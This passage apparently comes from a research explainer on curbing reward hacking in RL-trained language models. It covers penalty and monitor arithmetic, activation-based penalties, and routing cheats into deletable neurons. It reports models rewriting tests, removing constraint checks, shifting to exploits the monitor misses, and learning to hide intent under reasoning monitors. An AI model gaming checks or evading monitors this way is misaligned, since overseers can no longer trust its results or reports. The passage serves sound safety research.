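A penalty from the start of training has an easier job than one after a takeover, because the exploit is still rare and its logit moves by nearly full-sized steps. The difficulty is to catch it. Suppose a response earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing, and a monitor catches a fraction c of exploits at random and subtracts P from their reward. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, the exploit's mean reward stays above that of a failed attempt unless

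P > 3/c.

With c = 0.8, P has to exceed 3.75.

Group normalization changes this condition too. A lone exploit among failed attempts gets +3.87 if the monitor misses it, and −3.87 if the monitor catches it and P is above 3. The average is negative whenever the monitor catches more than half of these exploits. A moderately good monitor is therefore enough while exploits are rare, and raising P further has no effect. Once exploits are common, several share a group and the averages shift, so the same monitor may no longer be enough.

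*From Rebound to Remedy* subtracts its penalty before normalizing, because normalization could otherwise undo the discount. The group's mean and standard deviation then already reflect the penalty. The penalty depends on a score computed from the model's internal activations, along a direction that distinguishes shortcut-taking from honest effort. The stronger version cut the final exploit rate of Phi-4-mini from 99.9% to 24.9% and that of Qwen3-8B from 75.2% to 16.0%. A penalty from a language-model judge left Phi-4-mini at 31.6%. Because the activation score matters only relative to the rest of the group, the method should weaken when all the responses are similar exploits. The experiments applied it only from the beginning of training.

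Real monitors miss particular kinds of exploit rather than a random share. Ward and colleagues simulated this in Countdown-Code with a monitor that caught every trivial rewrite of the test function and nothing else. After fine-tuning on a few cheats, their Qwen3-8B initially used the trivial rewrite in 2.0% of responses and removed a constraint check, another exploit, in 1.6%. Without a penalty, most responses ended up using the trivial rewrite. With a penalty, the model stopped using it and removed the constraint check in about 26% of responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

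The bandit would do the same. After the penalty, the best arm was no longer the best, and the runner-up was another exploit with nearly the same starting probability and no penalty. A designer who looked only at the monitor's reports would have seen a cheating rate of zero. Khursheed and colleagues cite a related finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its intent.

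Ward and colleagues avoid the contest between arms by adding two small sets of new neurons to the model and leaving the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags a response, only one set, the sacrificial one, learns from it. Both sets learn from all other responses, and after training the researchers delete the sacrificial set. In the Countdown experiment, the full model used the trivial rewrite in up to 38% of responses, and deleting the sacrificial set brought cheating of every kind to nearly zero. When it had no way to cheat, the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the starting model did. Cheats that the monitor could not detect did not emerge either, perhaps because the detectable one was rewarded throughout training and the model had nothing to gain from the others.

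The deletion takes a single step and needs no honest samples, so the escape time doesn't apply to it. But the routing has to be in place before the exploit takes over, and Ward and colleagues also trained the remaining model separately on programming problems without loopholes. Without the routing, the same procedure still left about 22% of responses cheating. They tested the method with reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and on a 32-billion-parameter model only by training it to imitate recorded responses.
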